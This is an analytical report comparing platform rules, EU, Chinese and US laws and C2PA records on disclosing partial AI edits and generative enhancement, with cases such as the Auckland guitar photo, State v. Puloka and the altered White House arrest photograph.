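YouTube's disclosure rule lists altered footage of real places separately, which matters because the phrase "what actually happened" suits events better than places. When YouTube introduced the rule in 2024, one example was a real cityscape made to look different from reality, according to Boing Boing's *YouTube requires realistic AI to be labeled* (2024). The current examples include AI-made extra footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion. A hotel that erases a power station from the view behind its beach should therefore disclose the edit, even though no event has changed.

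YouTube's disclosure rules are looser for backgrounds that viewers don't rely on for information. For example, a creator can use AI to generate or extend a backdrop that simulates a moving car without disclosing it. The April version of the rules paired this example with one that did require disclosure, a famous car chase altered to include a celebrity who was not in the film.

The position of YouTube's label for altered content used to depend mainly on the topic. In 2024, YouTube said in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* that the label would appear on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health and elections, and in the description for most others. The position now depends mainly on whether the content looks photographic. YouTube may put the label for photorealistic or meaningfully altered content on the player for Shorts and directly below longer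 videos. The label for other AI content, including "minor edits like beauty filters", goes in the description. A video can therefore be labeled for a beauty filter that its creator did not have to disclose.

YouTube itself also labels content made with its AI tools, content its systems detect as AI-made or altered, and content with C2PA metadata. Creators can usually correct a mistaken label, but not one based on C2PA metadata or on YouTube's own tools. YouTube presumably means C2PA metadata that mentions AI, since otherwise an untouched recording from a camera that signs its files would get a permanent AI label. Even so, a creator who repairs a scratched clip with a program that records the use of AI could get a label they cannot remove, although that kind of repair is on YouTube's list of exemptions.

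Disclosure on YouTube does not reduce a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, so creators who are unsure whether to disclose lose little by doing so. Those who consistently fail to disclose risk having their videos removed or being suspended from YouTube's revenue-sharing programme.

### TikTok

*TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide from the software company Hootsuite, summarises TikTok's Community Guidelines dated 24 September 2026. Creators must label realistic content that AI made or altered. They must also label media edited by any method to show someone saying or doing something they didn't, or to make them unrecognisable. *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to terms of use, quotes TikTok's own summary, which likewise covers "AI or editing".

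Of the four platforms, TikTok comes closest to having a rule about removing bystanders. Its guidelines from September 2025 until the latest revision required a label when a creator added or removed a background, object or person "in a misleading way". Rodrigue describes the current rule similarly, with no label required for minor clean-ups.

Because the rules depend on an edit's effect, the same technique can count as either a minor or a significant edit. TikTok listed cropping among the small edits that need no label, but counted cropping or cutting phrases "to change meaning" as significant editing. Drawing this line was among the difficulties TikTok faced when it first wrote the policy, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. In the version that took effect in May 2024, TikTok (2024) still counted "certain face filters"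 as significant editing, but everyday makeup filters are now exempt.

TikTok's advertising rules are more lenient than Meta's about edited backgrounds. *Misleading and false content* (2025) lists removing or modifying a background among the "insignificant" AI edits, along with brightness changes and noise reduction. Its examples of significant changes are wholly generated material and a "primary subject" who appears to do or say something false. An advertiser could therefore erase the crowd around a resort's pool without a label, even though the crowd might matter more to a guest than anything else in the picture. Meta gives background generation as an example of a significant edit to an advertising image, and adds an "AI info" label.

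Some fakes are unacceptable on TikTok even with a label. Until September the guidelines banned AI-made or significantly edited content that misled people about a crisis, or that falsely showed a public figure "being degraded, harassed, or linked to criminal behavior". They also banned using a private person's likeness without consent. The altered arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would probably have broken one of these rules, because the invented tears arguably degrade her if she is a public figure, and she did not consent if she is a private person. The poster's best defence would have been TikTok's allowance for humour, which expressly includes memes.

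TikTok (2025) says it also identifies AI content itself, using detection models and C2PA metadata, and was testing an invisible watermark for files that lose their metadata when edited or reposted. The company had labelled over 1.3 billion videos by November 2025, and more than 3 billion items by 2026, according to C2PA. Neither total counts invented scenes separately from real footage that has one AI edit.

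The public checking tool that TikTok launched in November 2026 also does not distinguish edited media from generated media. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* that anyone can upload an image or video to see whether somebody "generated or edited" it with TikTok's AI features. A negative result does not rule out the use of other companies' tools.

### X

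X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans users from sharing media as authentic if it has been "significantly and deceptively" altered in a way that fundamentally changes its meaning and could cause widespread public confusion, affect public safety or cause serious harm. The rule applies to any method of alteration, including filters and enhancements that change the meaning and the removal of visual or audio information. It also covers unaltered media shared with a false date, place or description, which none of the marking and labelling laws cover.

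X's wording therefore covers the removal of a bystander, but only in serious cases. Deleting a stranger from a beach scene changes little. A deletion that ruins one person's alibi might not confuse the public, but it could still count as serious harm. X may also take no action if it cannot reliably tell whether the media is misleading, which is likely when no original is available.

X's published penalties range from reduced reach to suspension and do not include labels, but X has used one. In November 2025, a "Manipulated media" tag linking to the Authenticity page appeared on a faked video about an account's location, according to PiunikaWeb's *X launches manipulated media labels* (2025). Elon Musk promoted the feature in January 2026 with the words "Edited visuals warning". PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026) found no explanation of exactly how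 the feature worked and noted that the White House's altered arrest photograph did not have the tag.

### The Oversight Board and the Biden video

Meta's current approach began with a video edited without AI. In October 2022 President Joe Biden voted with his adult granddaughter and placed an "I Voted" sticker on her chest, where she had shown him to put it. A Facebook user later posted a clip that looped the moment of contact, so that he appeared to be touching her inappropriately. Every frame was genuine, and Meta left the clip up because its manipulated media policy covered only video that AI had altered to make people appear to say words they had not said.

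In February 2024, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled that Meta had applied its policy correctly but called the policy incoherent. The Board argued that altered footage made without AI is common and can mislead as badly as AI-made footage, and that showing someone doing something they never did can be as harmful as inventing their words. It wanted the rule to be based on the harm Meta was trying to prevent, such as interference with elections, regardless of the editing technique. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it, because labels restrict speech less.

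Meta accepted much of the Oversight Board's advice in April 2024. It announced that it would stop removing content solely under the old policy, label a much wider range of video, audio and images, and add a more prominent label where altered content created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. The high-risk label follows the Board's reasoning closely. The ordinary label, Meta's most widely used remedy, does not, because it depends on how the content was made, which the Board had asked Meta to focus on less. Meta proposed to apply it when uploaders declared AI content or when its systems found industry-standard signs of AI in the file. The looped Biden clip had no such signs.

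The Board returned to this gap in a 2025 decision. Someone had added sound and text to footage of a real protest in Serbia, making it look like a rally for Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president. The Board agreed that the video could stay up but held that it needed the high-risk label. The crowd and its size were real, and only the added sound and text misrepresented the protest's purpose.

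A rule based on risk takes more work to enforce than one based on metadata. Software can find a metadata code in millions of files a day, but a person has to know what a protest was about before deciding that the soundtrack on a video of it is misleading. Platforms therefore have good reason to use codes for most of their labels, provided that the labels don't imply more than the codes can support, as Meta's first label did.

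### "Made with AI"

Meta began showing "Made with AI" labels in May 2024, and photographers soon found them on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained that Instagram had labelled his picture of a basketball game. He suspected that a change in how Adobe's cropping tool saved files had caused this, and said the label stayed even though he had unticked it. Other photographers traced labels to Photoshop's Generative Fill. Using it to remove a tiny speck triggered a label, while removing the same speck with an older retouching tool did not.

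The cause was the files' digital source types and similar metadata. Photoshop could accurately record that a generative model had contributed to a picture, but Meta's systems read that record and showed viewers a label describing the whole picture as AI-made. Data Phoenix's *Meta modifies its media labeling strategy* notes that content edited with a feature like generative fill "is certainly not made with AI", but also that it was unclear whether such an edit explained every label. Souza's suspicion about cropping remained unconfirmed.

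The photographers had two complaints, often raised together. They said "made" was the wrong verb for a retouched photograph. They also thought it unfair that two identical-looking pictures, both with the same speck removed, were treated differently because one photographer had used a newer tool. Better wording could address only the first complaint.

In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info". The new phrase no longer implied that AI had made the whole picture, and viewers could select the label for an explanation. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label* describes this as an attempt to stop people confusing generated media with lightly retouched media. Meta still applied the label based on signs of AI in the file, so an image could be labeled even if AI had only removed a speck.

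Two months later Meta began labeling edited content differently from generated content. For material that AI had only edited, it moved the notice from beneath the user's name to a menu at the top right of the post, where an entry was supposed to describe what had changed. Wholly generated images kept the visible label. MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools* connected the decision with the Oversight Board's concern for free expression, and objected that users would find it harder to tell originals from modified images.

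The new arrangement largely solved the photographers' problem, since few people would open a menu and think less of a portrait because a dust spot had been removed. But Meta sorted content by how much of it came from AI, so a serious partial edit can get a less visible notice than a harmless generated image. A generated picture of an imaginary sunset has a notice under the user's name. If Meta's systems classified the arrest photograph as edited, its AI notice would appear only in the menu, unless someone at Meta decided that it also deserved the high-risk label.

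Meta's disclosure rule for uploaders has a larger gap. According to its help page, Meta requires labels for content such as a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market or a reel with a realistic AI voiceover, but not for images. A user who adds tears to a photograph and posts it on Instagram therefore has no duty to disclose the edit, however realistic it is. Any ordinary label would have to come from Meta's own detection, which fails if the metadata and other signals are gone. Meta is stricter than TikTok on sound, since TikTok exempts generic synthetic narrators.

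The dividing line is different for advertising. Under rules that Meta (2025) announced in February for ads made with its own AI tools, the label appears next to the word "Sponsored" if the tools have added a photorealistic person. Other labels can stay in the menu. The label's position therefore depends on what the AI added to the picture, and one AI-generated customer in a real shop is enough to make it visible.

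### Faked speech and the missing bystander

YouTube, TikTok and Meta all consider, in some form, whether altered content looks realistic. Like the EU's resemblance condition, this criterion excludes almost no partial edits. The decision therefore depends on whether the alteration is "meaningful" (YouTube's term) or "significant" (TikTok's).

The rule is usually easy to apply to faked speech because it depends only on whether the person said the words. If an editor changes "I will not resign" to "I will resign", the uploader and the speaker both know that the speaker never said the second sentence. Nobody has to study the audience or guess how people will use the clip, and it doesn't matter that the change may last only a fifth of a second.

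Suppose a creator films a seaside promenade and uses AI to erase a man leaning on the railing. The edit doesn't make anyone left in the video appear to say or do something they didn't. YouTube's rule suggests disclosure because the creator altered footage of a real place, but the creator may treat the edit as minor if it is mainly aesthetic and misleads nobody about what happened. TikTok's rule depends on whether the removal is misleading. Both answers depend on why people watch the video, and the creator cannot foresee every later use of it. A viewer choosing a holiday wouldn't care about one missing man, but would care if the creator had erased two hundred people.

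Platforms are better placed than toolmakers to deal with this. They can see the caption, the account and the number of viewers, and they can add a label weeks after the upload. But nothing prompts them to look for it. If someone fakes a politician's words, the politician will complain and reporters will search for the original speech. Viewers of the promenade do not know that anyone is missing, so they have nothing to report. The altered arrest photograph was easy to expose largely because the unaltered version was already online.

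Platforms could ask uploaders a plainer question, such as whether they had removed a person from real footage. Uploaders would not have to decide what counts as misleading, and the platform could keep the answer in a menu until a dispute made it relevant. The question would apply to every wedding video with a stranger edited out of the background, so it would be tolerable only if the notice stayed discreet. Creators could still lie, as they can when answering the current questions.

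## Enhancement tools that invent detail

Sharpening and noise removal appear on most lists of harmless edits, including those in the European Commission's guidelines, India's exemption and YouTube's disclosure rules. The lists are based on the assumption that sharpening or removing noise from a picture does not change its content, but some tools people now use to make pictures clearer add content.

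In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of an officer and three music shop workers holding a bass guitar that police had recovered years after its theft. The post described it as a Fender worth $4,299, but the guitar in the picture carried the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the price. Police admitted that a staff member had used AI "to enhance the focus", according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ. The Otago Daily Times also reported the admission in *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* (2026). The shop's manager said the stolen bass was a Fender, so the tool had changed the brand shown in the picture.

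### Many sharp pictures fit one blurred picture

Traditional sharpening raises the contrast around edges already in the picture. Traditional enlargement, called interpolation, calculates new pixels from the recorded ones by a fixed formula. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest recorded pixel, and the bicubic method blends several nearby ones. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same file gets the same result.

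Generative upscaling uses a model that has learned from a very large number of other pictures which fine detail usually goes with a given blur. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch calls the output a prediction of what the missing detail should look like. The model might be a diffusion model like those that fill masked regions, but here it generates the whole frame, guided by the blurred picture.

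Suppose a face takes up 20 by 20 pixels, or 400 in total, in a frame from a security camera. Enlarging the frame fourfold in each direction makes the face 80 by 80, or 6,400 pixels, 6,000 of which the camera never recorded. That number is the same if the software merely copies neighbouring pixels, so it does not show whether a tool has invented anything. Interpolation calculates the added pixels only from the 400 recorded ones, while a generative model also uses what it learned from pictures of other people's faces.

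The model has to draw on other pictures because the blurred one does not contain the missing detail. For example, an enlargement might replace one mid-grey pixel with a block of sixteen pixels, each either black or white. There are 12,870 possible blocks with eight black and eight white pixels, and they all average to the same grey. Some contain a vertical stripe, some a horizontal one, and most look like random speckle. The surrounding pixels make many of these blocks implausible, which is why upscaled pictures often look right, but several plausible ones may remain.

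This also makes the invention hard to measure. If software shrinks the enlarged picture back to its original size by averaging, all 12,870 blocks turn back into exactly the original grey pixel. A toolmaker that tested for a "substantial alteration" this way would find none, even if the enlargement showed a logo that the guitar never had.

According to Resch, researchers proved in a 2024 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that the more realistic a restored picture looks, the higher the minimum uncertainty about the true scene. A perfectly realistic result carries at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the task. An example with a simpler measure, average squared error, shows how a factor of two can arise. Suppose a smudge on a sign is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A program that paints it grey (0.5) is always wrong by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. A program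 that has to produce a realistic sign must choose black or white at random. It is right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. The grey smudge looks worse, but it at least lets a viewer see that the true colour is unknown.

The proof does not establish how often any particular product gets a face or a sign wrong, which depends heavily on the input. A model enlarging a distant figure has very little recorded detail to follow, far less than one enlarging a sharp portrait. People are most likely to use an enhancement tool when the detail they care about is missing.

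Comparing repeated runs or successive frames can reveal some invented detail. Resch notes that the same video can produce different results on different runs, and that a logo or tattoo may change shape from one frame to the next. Detail that changes in this way did not come from the recording, but consistent detail may also be invented, because a model could add the same common logo every time.

### Enhanced suspects and victims

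After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released photographs of a person of interest, and X users asked the chatbot Grok to improve them. CBS News found that one AI-enhanced picture showed a man who looked much older than the 22-year-old later arrested. PolitiFact reported that Grok had replaced the US flag on the man's shirt with a white patch of random shapes and distorted his sunglasses. When a user again asked for better quality, the man in the new image resembled Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan politician.

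The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared one of the enhanced pictures as a "much clearer image" than those in the media, and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, from the local station FOX 13, replied that the picture was clearer because it was fake. The tool had invented a face and also destroyed a detail that a witness might have recognised, the flag on the shirt, which was visible in the FBI's photograph.

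In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to remove the mask. This is an extreme case of enhancement, because the camera had recorded nothing of the covered part of his face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes how the resulting face circulated with the name Steve Grove, and how people then attacked at least two men of that name who had no connection with the shooting, including a gun shop owner in Missouri. NPR could not immediately establish where the name came from, so the invented face may not have led anyone to it, but it probably made the accusation more convincing. Hany Farid, who specialises in analysing digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear picture may still be useless for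 identifying anyone.

Later that month federal agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city, and someone enhanced a grainy frame from a video of the shooting. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found sharp but false detail where the original frame was blurry. An agent had no head, and Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) noted that a leg had merged with a gun on the ground. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor. His office told AFP that staff had not realised the image was "slightly edited" (*'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate*, 2026).

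Some people who saw the enhanced frame claimed that Pretti was holding a weapon. AFP reported that analysis of the verified footage showed he was holding a phone. A phone that looks slightly more like a gun is a less obvious error than a missing head, but it matters far more to the question of whether the agents were in danger.

An enhancer can also change a picture that was already clear enough to recognise the person in it. The news channel MS NOW showed an enhanced version of Pretti's staff portrait in which his shoulders look broader, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). Critics accused the channel of making him more handsome. MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without realising it was altered. A more flattering picture might win a victim sympathy, so the change is not trivial, even if nobody intended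 it.

At least one police force has stopped using AI to enhance photographs of suspects because of this risk. Weston (2026) reported in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence* that the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, ended the practice in September 2026. His office had just withdrawn an altered picture that it had posted to help identify people connected with a break-in at a motor speedway.

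### State v. Puloka

A court in Washington State had faced the problem two years earlier. Prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed the shooting on an iPhone for about ten seconds, and the defence wanted to show the jury a version its expert had processed with AI software from Topaz Labs. Puloka claimed self-defence and said the video would show him trying to calm the situation, according to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*.

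According to court documents cited in KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, the defence's expert had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. He said the original was blurred and blocky, and that the software had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He did not know what videos the model was trained on, or whether it used generative AI.

The prosecution's expert, certified forensic video analyst Grant Fredericks, testified that the software had produced about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and both added and removed information. He did not object to enlargement itself. Forensic analysts have used nearest-neighbour and bicubic enlargement for decades, and other analysts can reproduce the results. Guidance from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, whose members include US law enforcement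 agencies, favours nearest-neighbour enlargement for small objects. That method leaves ugly square blocks, but they show how little the camera recorded.

The court excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Under Washington's version of the *Frye* test, a party offering evidence based on a novel technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The judge took that community to be forensic video analysts, not film-makers. He found that the analysts had neither peer-reviewed nor accepted the software and could not reproduce its results. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that the video also failed the state's rules on reliable expert evidence and unfair prejudice. The judge said the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened".

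The jury saw the original instead and convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received a life sentence without parole. Resch found no published US decision by December 2025 that approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. However, a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one rested largely on what the defence had failed to prove. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expected that courts might accept such tools as the technology matures. Better testing could help by giving courts an error rate, but an error rate would not show which of the plausible details in a particular video were real.

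Resch suggests another argument for lawyers facing such evidence. US federal rules treat a duplicate much like an original if it "accurately reproduces the original". A copy with adjusted brightness often qualifies, but Resch considers some generative enhancements to be reconstructions and thinks whoever offers one as evidence should have to prove that it is reliable. Resch writes for the defence, and courts have not settled the point. Still, Resch distinguishes two kinds of edit that the exemption lists group under "clarity".

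### Detail added inside the phone

Phone cameras can add detail before the owner sees the picture. In March 2023 a Reddit user presented evidence that some Samsung phones recognised the moon and added texture that the camera could not resolve. Meding and Sorge find this evidence compelling, and Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning to improve pictures of the moon.

The moon is an unusually favourable example for the makers of such features because it always turns nearly the same face towards the Earth, so texture learned from other photographs is likely to be right. The picture may well be accurate about the moon but mislead its owner about how good the camera is. The same method would be much riskier with a distant face or a number plate, because the correct detail differs from one picture to the next.

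Enhancement inside the camera also removes the baseline that most rules rely on. When a retoucher sharpens a photo, someone can compare the result with the file from the camera. If the phone has already added texture, that file is itself enhanced, and a person checking a later edit would take the added texture for part of the original scene.

### Purpose, operation or result

Rules could classify an enhancement by what the tool is for, by how it works or by what appears in the result. The three approaches lead to the same classification for simple sharpening but to different ones for most of the cases above.

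| Edit | By purpose | By operation | By result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising contrast at existing edges | Enhancement | Enhancement | Enhancement |
| Nearest-neighbour enlargement | Enhancement | Enhancement | Enhancement |
| Generative noise removal that leaves every visible feature as it was | Enhancement | Generation | Enhancement |
| Moon texture added by a phone | Enhancement | Generation | New detail, probably accurate |
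| Sharpened bass with a new logo | Enhancement | Generation | New and false detail |

Purpose is the easiest criterion to apply, because both the toolmaker and the user know what a sharpening button is for. Most uses are harmless, so a rule based on purpose also avoids unnecessary marks on many family photographs. The exemption lists largely take this approach, although the EU and Indian rules add conditions about meaning. But a tool's purpose does not limit its output. In June 2025 a police officer in Westbrook, Maine, asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs, according to The Star's *US police say they mistakenly posted AI-generated drug seizure photo on Facebook* (2025). The software also altered the packaging and other parts of the evidence, the department said in a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Maine Agency Apologizes for Using AI to Edit Evidence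 Photo*, and nobody there noticed before posting the image.

A rule based on the operation would exempt fixed formulas and cover generative models, whatever the feature is called. This is close to the distinction Fredericks drew in court. Its main advantage is that the toolmaker can apply it once, when building the software, without knowing anything about the picture. But it would also mark every photograph that a generative noise remover had cleaned without visibly changing it, and the mark would become less informative as such models spread through phones and editing programs. Users could not easily check whether a tool was generative either. In *Puloka*, the defence's expert could not say whether the tool he had used was.

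Viewers care whether the logo was on the guitar, not how the software drew it. The test therefore has to be whether the output shows a feature, such as a word, a face or an object, that the recorded data do not determine. Testing for anything the sensor did not record would catch almost every photograph, because cameras usually calculate two of the three colour values at each point.

World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the rules for its 2026 photojournalism contest, allows AI enhancement tools only if they do not significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information or remove information that the camera captured. Limited noise removal may be acceptable, and the organisers and the jury decide how much is too much. The rules ban all AI enlarging tools, including Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI. World Press Photo's 2023 rules made the same distinction.

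The contest states its principle in terms of results but enforces part of it by type of tool. That is sensible because a jury would struggle to prove that a particular eyelash was invented. But an enlargement that added nothing false would still be disqualified, and a heavy-handed noise remover needs individual judgement. This approach is workable for the contest because it has forensic experts, a jury for doubtful cases and entrants who have agreed to the rules. The photographer Glyn Dewis writes in *Focus Stacking, AI and What Counts as a Photograph* that phone pictures are eligible only if the photographer used the standard mode, and that a fair amount of ordinary, honest photography falls outside the rules. A law that covered every phone could not be that strict.

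Toolmakers might still borrow part of the idea. Their software cannot determine whether an invented logo is correct, but it can compare the picture before and after enhancement. If text recognition finds a readable word only in the output, or if a blurred oval has become a face that software can match to a person, the tool could mark the file and warn the user. The check would also flag some words that sharpening had correctly made legible, but that seems acceptable because the mark is invisible. It would have caught the Squier logo if the lettering in the original was unreadable. It would have been less useful for Pretti's phone, which was visible as an indistinct object before the enhancement and was still an object afterwards.

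## The same edits under each definition

The table below covers eight edits in nine cases, because the removal of a passer-by appears in both a news report and an advertisement. In each case, someone edits a real photograph or recording with a generative AI tool, and a professional publishes the result under the rules in force in December 2026.

In the EU column, the toolmaker must add the mark and the publisher must add the label. In the China column, the tool is an online service, so every edit gets a file mark and the only uncertainty is whether it also needs a visible label. "Hidden mark" in the US column refers to California's AI Transparency Act. The platform column mainly covers YouTube and TikTok because Meta does not require uploaders to label still images.

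Each cell starts with O or R. O means the rule-maker's text, guidance or published example names the edit or a very similar one. R means the cell is an interpretation that no official example confirms, so a regulator or court could decide otherwise.

| Edit | EU mark | EU label | China | US state law | C2PA record | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by removed, news report | O: depends on whether the removal changes meaning and substance | O: depends on whether the editing goes beyond standard editorial practice | R: mark; visible label depends on whether the content changes significantly | R: hidden mark | O: "edited", with the AI composite code | O: TikTok label depends on whether the removal misleads |
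| Passer-by removed, advertisement | O: depends on whether the removal changes meaning and substance | O: none if the change is clearly aesthetic | R: mark; visible label depends on whether the content changes significantly | R: hidden mark | O: "edited", with the AI composite code | O: none under TikTok's advertising rules |
| Grey sky made blue | R: none, unless the change is extreme and alters the message | R: depends on whether viewers rely on the picture for the weather | R: mark; probably no visible label | R: none for recolouring; hidden mark for a newly painted sky | R: "adjusted colour", or "edited" for a newly painted sky | O: none on YouTube or TikTok |
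| Frame extended at its edges | O: none | O: usually none in a product advertisement | R: mark; visible label depends on what the new margin shows | R: hidden mark | O: AI composite code | R: YouTube disclosure depends on whether a real place changes meaningfully |
| Tears added to a real arrest photograph | R: mark | R: label | R: mark and visible label | R: hidden mark; election laws depend on timing and purpose | R: "edited", with the AI composite code; marking the region is optional | R: disclosure on YouTube and TikTok; none on Meta for a still |
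| Body slimmed | O: mark | R: depends on whether viewers rely on the body shape | R: mark; visible label depends on whether identifying features change significantly | R: hidden mark | R: depends on the action name the software company chose | R: probably none on YouTube, as a beauty filter |
| Blurred face sharpened by a generative model | R: depends on whether the face changes substantially | R: depends on whether viewers use the picture to recognise someone | R: mark; visible label depends on whether identifying features change significantly | R: none | O: "enhanced"; the AI code varies | O: none on YouTube |
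| Empty room furnished | R: mark | O: label | R: mark; visible label depends on whether the picture might mislead | O: hidden mark; an agent must add a notice and a link to the original | O: "placed" or "edited", with the AI composite code | R: YouTube disclosure depends on whether a real place changes meaningfully |
| Real speech dubbed, with matching lips | O: mark | R: label | R: mark and visible label | R: hidden mark; may need the speaker's consent | R: an entry for the AI edit; the time span is optional | O: depends on whose voice it is; YouTube exempts creators who dub themselves |

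Official examples support only 20 of the 54 answers, and none in the China column. The tears are the only edit for which every answer is an interpretation, yet the answers are nearly the same under all the rules. Rule-makers may have used their examples mainly for borderline edits. The European Commission's list, for instance, describes dust spots and horizon levelling in more detail than false expressions.

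### One removed passer-by, two uses

The newspaper and the advertiser publish identical files. California's hidden mark, China's file mark and the C2PA record depend only on the edit, so they are the same in both cases. The EU label and TikTok's rules also depend on how the file is used. In the EU, this is because of the false-appearance condition.

How a picture is used can also change who has to decide. If a freelance photographer erases the passer-by on a newspaper's behalf and under its control, the newspaper is the deployer. If a shoe company commissions an advertisement and leaves all decisions about AI to its agency, the European Commission regards the agency as the deployer. The agency then has to judge whether the picture misleads people about a product that its client knows better than it does.

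The toolmaker cannot tell whether a picture is for a newspaper or an advertisement. If it treats the removal as minor and leaves the file unmarked, the newspaper may still have to label the picture, but its picture desk can't tell from the file that AI was involved. If it marks every removal, the shoe advertisement carries a mark that its viewers don't need. Advertisers get some relief because the Commission requires marks only on the final output, not on drafts that stay inside a closed production process.

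A newspaper association could reduce the uncertainty a little by agreeing on common labelling practices for its sector, which the EU's voluntary code, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), allows. These practices concern how members disclose a deep fake. The Act defines what a deep fake is, so an association can't decide that erasing a passer-by never creates one.

### The sharpened face

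California and YouTube both exempt this edit because their lists of exceptions include sharpening. China requires a mark in the file because its rules explicitly cover image enhancement.

The Commission's list can be read either way on upscaling a blurred face. It exempts sharpening "for enhanced clarity" and pixel filling for the same purpose, which comes close to describing generative upscaling. But it requires a mark for "substantial facial modification". If a model turns a blurred oval into a recognisable stranger, both descriptions fit. The better reading is that the edit needs a mark, because the Commission does not treat an edit as standard if it materially changes the content's meaning. A toolmaker could reply that a blurred oval has no features to modify. China's visible-label rule has the same problem, because nobody can show that identifying features have changed if they were not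 visible in the original.

The EU label might be missing in the situations where an invented face does the most harm. If the AI-enhanced pictures of the man the FBI was looking for after Charlie Kirk's killing had been made and shared in the EU today, X users who sharpened the photographs in a personal capacity would not be deployers. A sheriff's office that only reposted one of the pictures would not be a deployer either, because the Commission excludes those who pass on content without having authority over the AI that made it, and only encourages them to inform viewers. If the police had sharpened the picture themselves, they might have relied on the exception for uses that the law authorises for investigating crime. The company behind the chatbot would have had to mark the file unless the sharpening exemption applied, but viewers would not have seen that mark.

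### The slimmed body and the furnished room

Under the Commission's list, the toolmaker has to mark every edit that slims a body, but the publisher's duty is less strict. In a magazine portrait, a slimmer waist might count as one of the cosmetic adjustments that the Commission often regards as insignificant. In an advertisement for a diet plan, the slimmer waist is evidence that the product works, so the advertiser would probably have to label it.

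In China, whether an edit needs a visible label depends mainly on whether it significantly changes the features that identify a person, which slimming a waist seldom does. YouTube's exemption for beauty filters depends on whether viewers could be misled about what happened. It is well suited to the magazine portrait but poorly suited to the diet advertisement, where a slimmer waist could mislead viewers about the diet's results.

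California's property law and the instructions for the EU's "modified" icon both expressly cover the furnished room, though it misleads far fewer people. An estate agent would have some grounds to object that buyers expect staged pictures and are not deceived by them, since the Commission lets audience expectations decide the matter for film sets. But some buyers have never seen a staged listing, and the Commission also takes inexperienced viewers into account.

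Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission lists room staging among the AI tools that do not interact directly with people, which could confuse agents. This means the toolmaker does not have to tell users they are dealing with an AI, as a chatbot's maker must, but it does not affect the mark or the label.

### The altered arrest photograph of January 2026

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest at 9:28 a.m. Eastern time on 22 January, according to an Associated Press fact check (The Journal, *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney*, 2026). Kristi Noem posted the original photograph at 10:21, and the White House posted its version at 10:54. The White House added text calling Levy Armstrong a "far-left agitator" and accusing her of "orchestrating church riots".

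The edit turned a neutral face into a weeping one. The AP found the agent's badge in the same position and the same lights shining through a curtain in both pictures, so they could not be photographs of two different moments. The agent's face is blurred in the White House version. If an AI tool had blurred it, the Commission's list would exempt the blur from marking, but the weeping face would still need a mark.

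The New York Times ran the picture through a detector from Resemble.AI, which found signs of manipulation, according to Hola America News' *Experts*. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reported that a first check with Google's SynthID indicated an edit with Google's AI tools, but a later one classified the picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. The Intercept revised its article and headline on 24 January.

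These results leave it uncertain which software made the tears, but the White House confirmed to CNN within hours that the image had been altered. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to an AP story in Fortune (2026). Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, gave the reply about memes, without apologising or explaining.

NOTUS described the use of digitally altered images in politics as "controversial and unregulated", which was largely accurate for this post on that day:

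- The EU's duties and California's duties for toolmakers did not begin until August.
- India's rules took effect four weeks after the post, and China's govern services offered in China.
- The state election laws require a link to an election, and the post did not refer to one.

X's policy against deceptive media was in force, but the post had no "Manipulated media" tag. The EU's Digital Services Act did not require X to label any particular picture.

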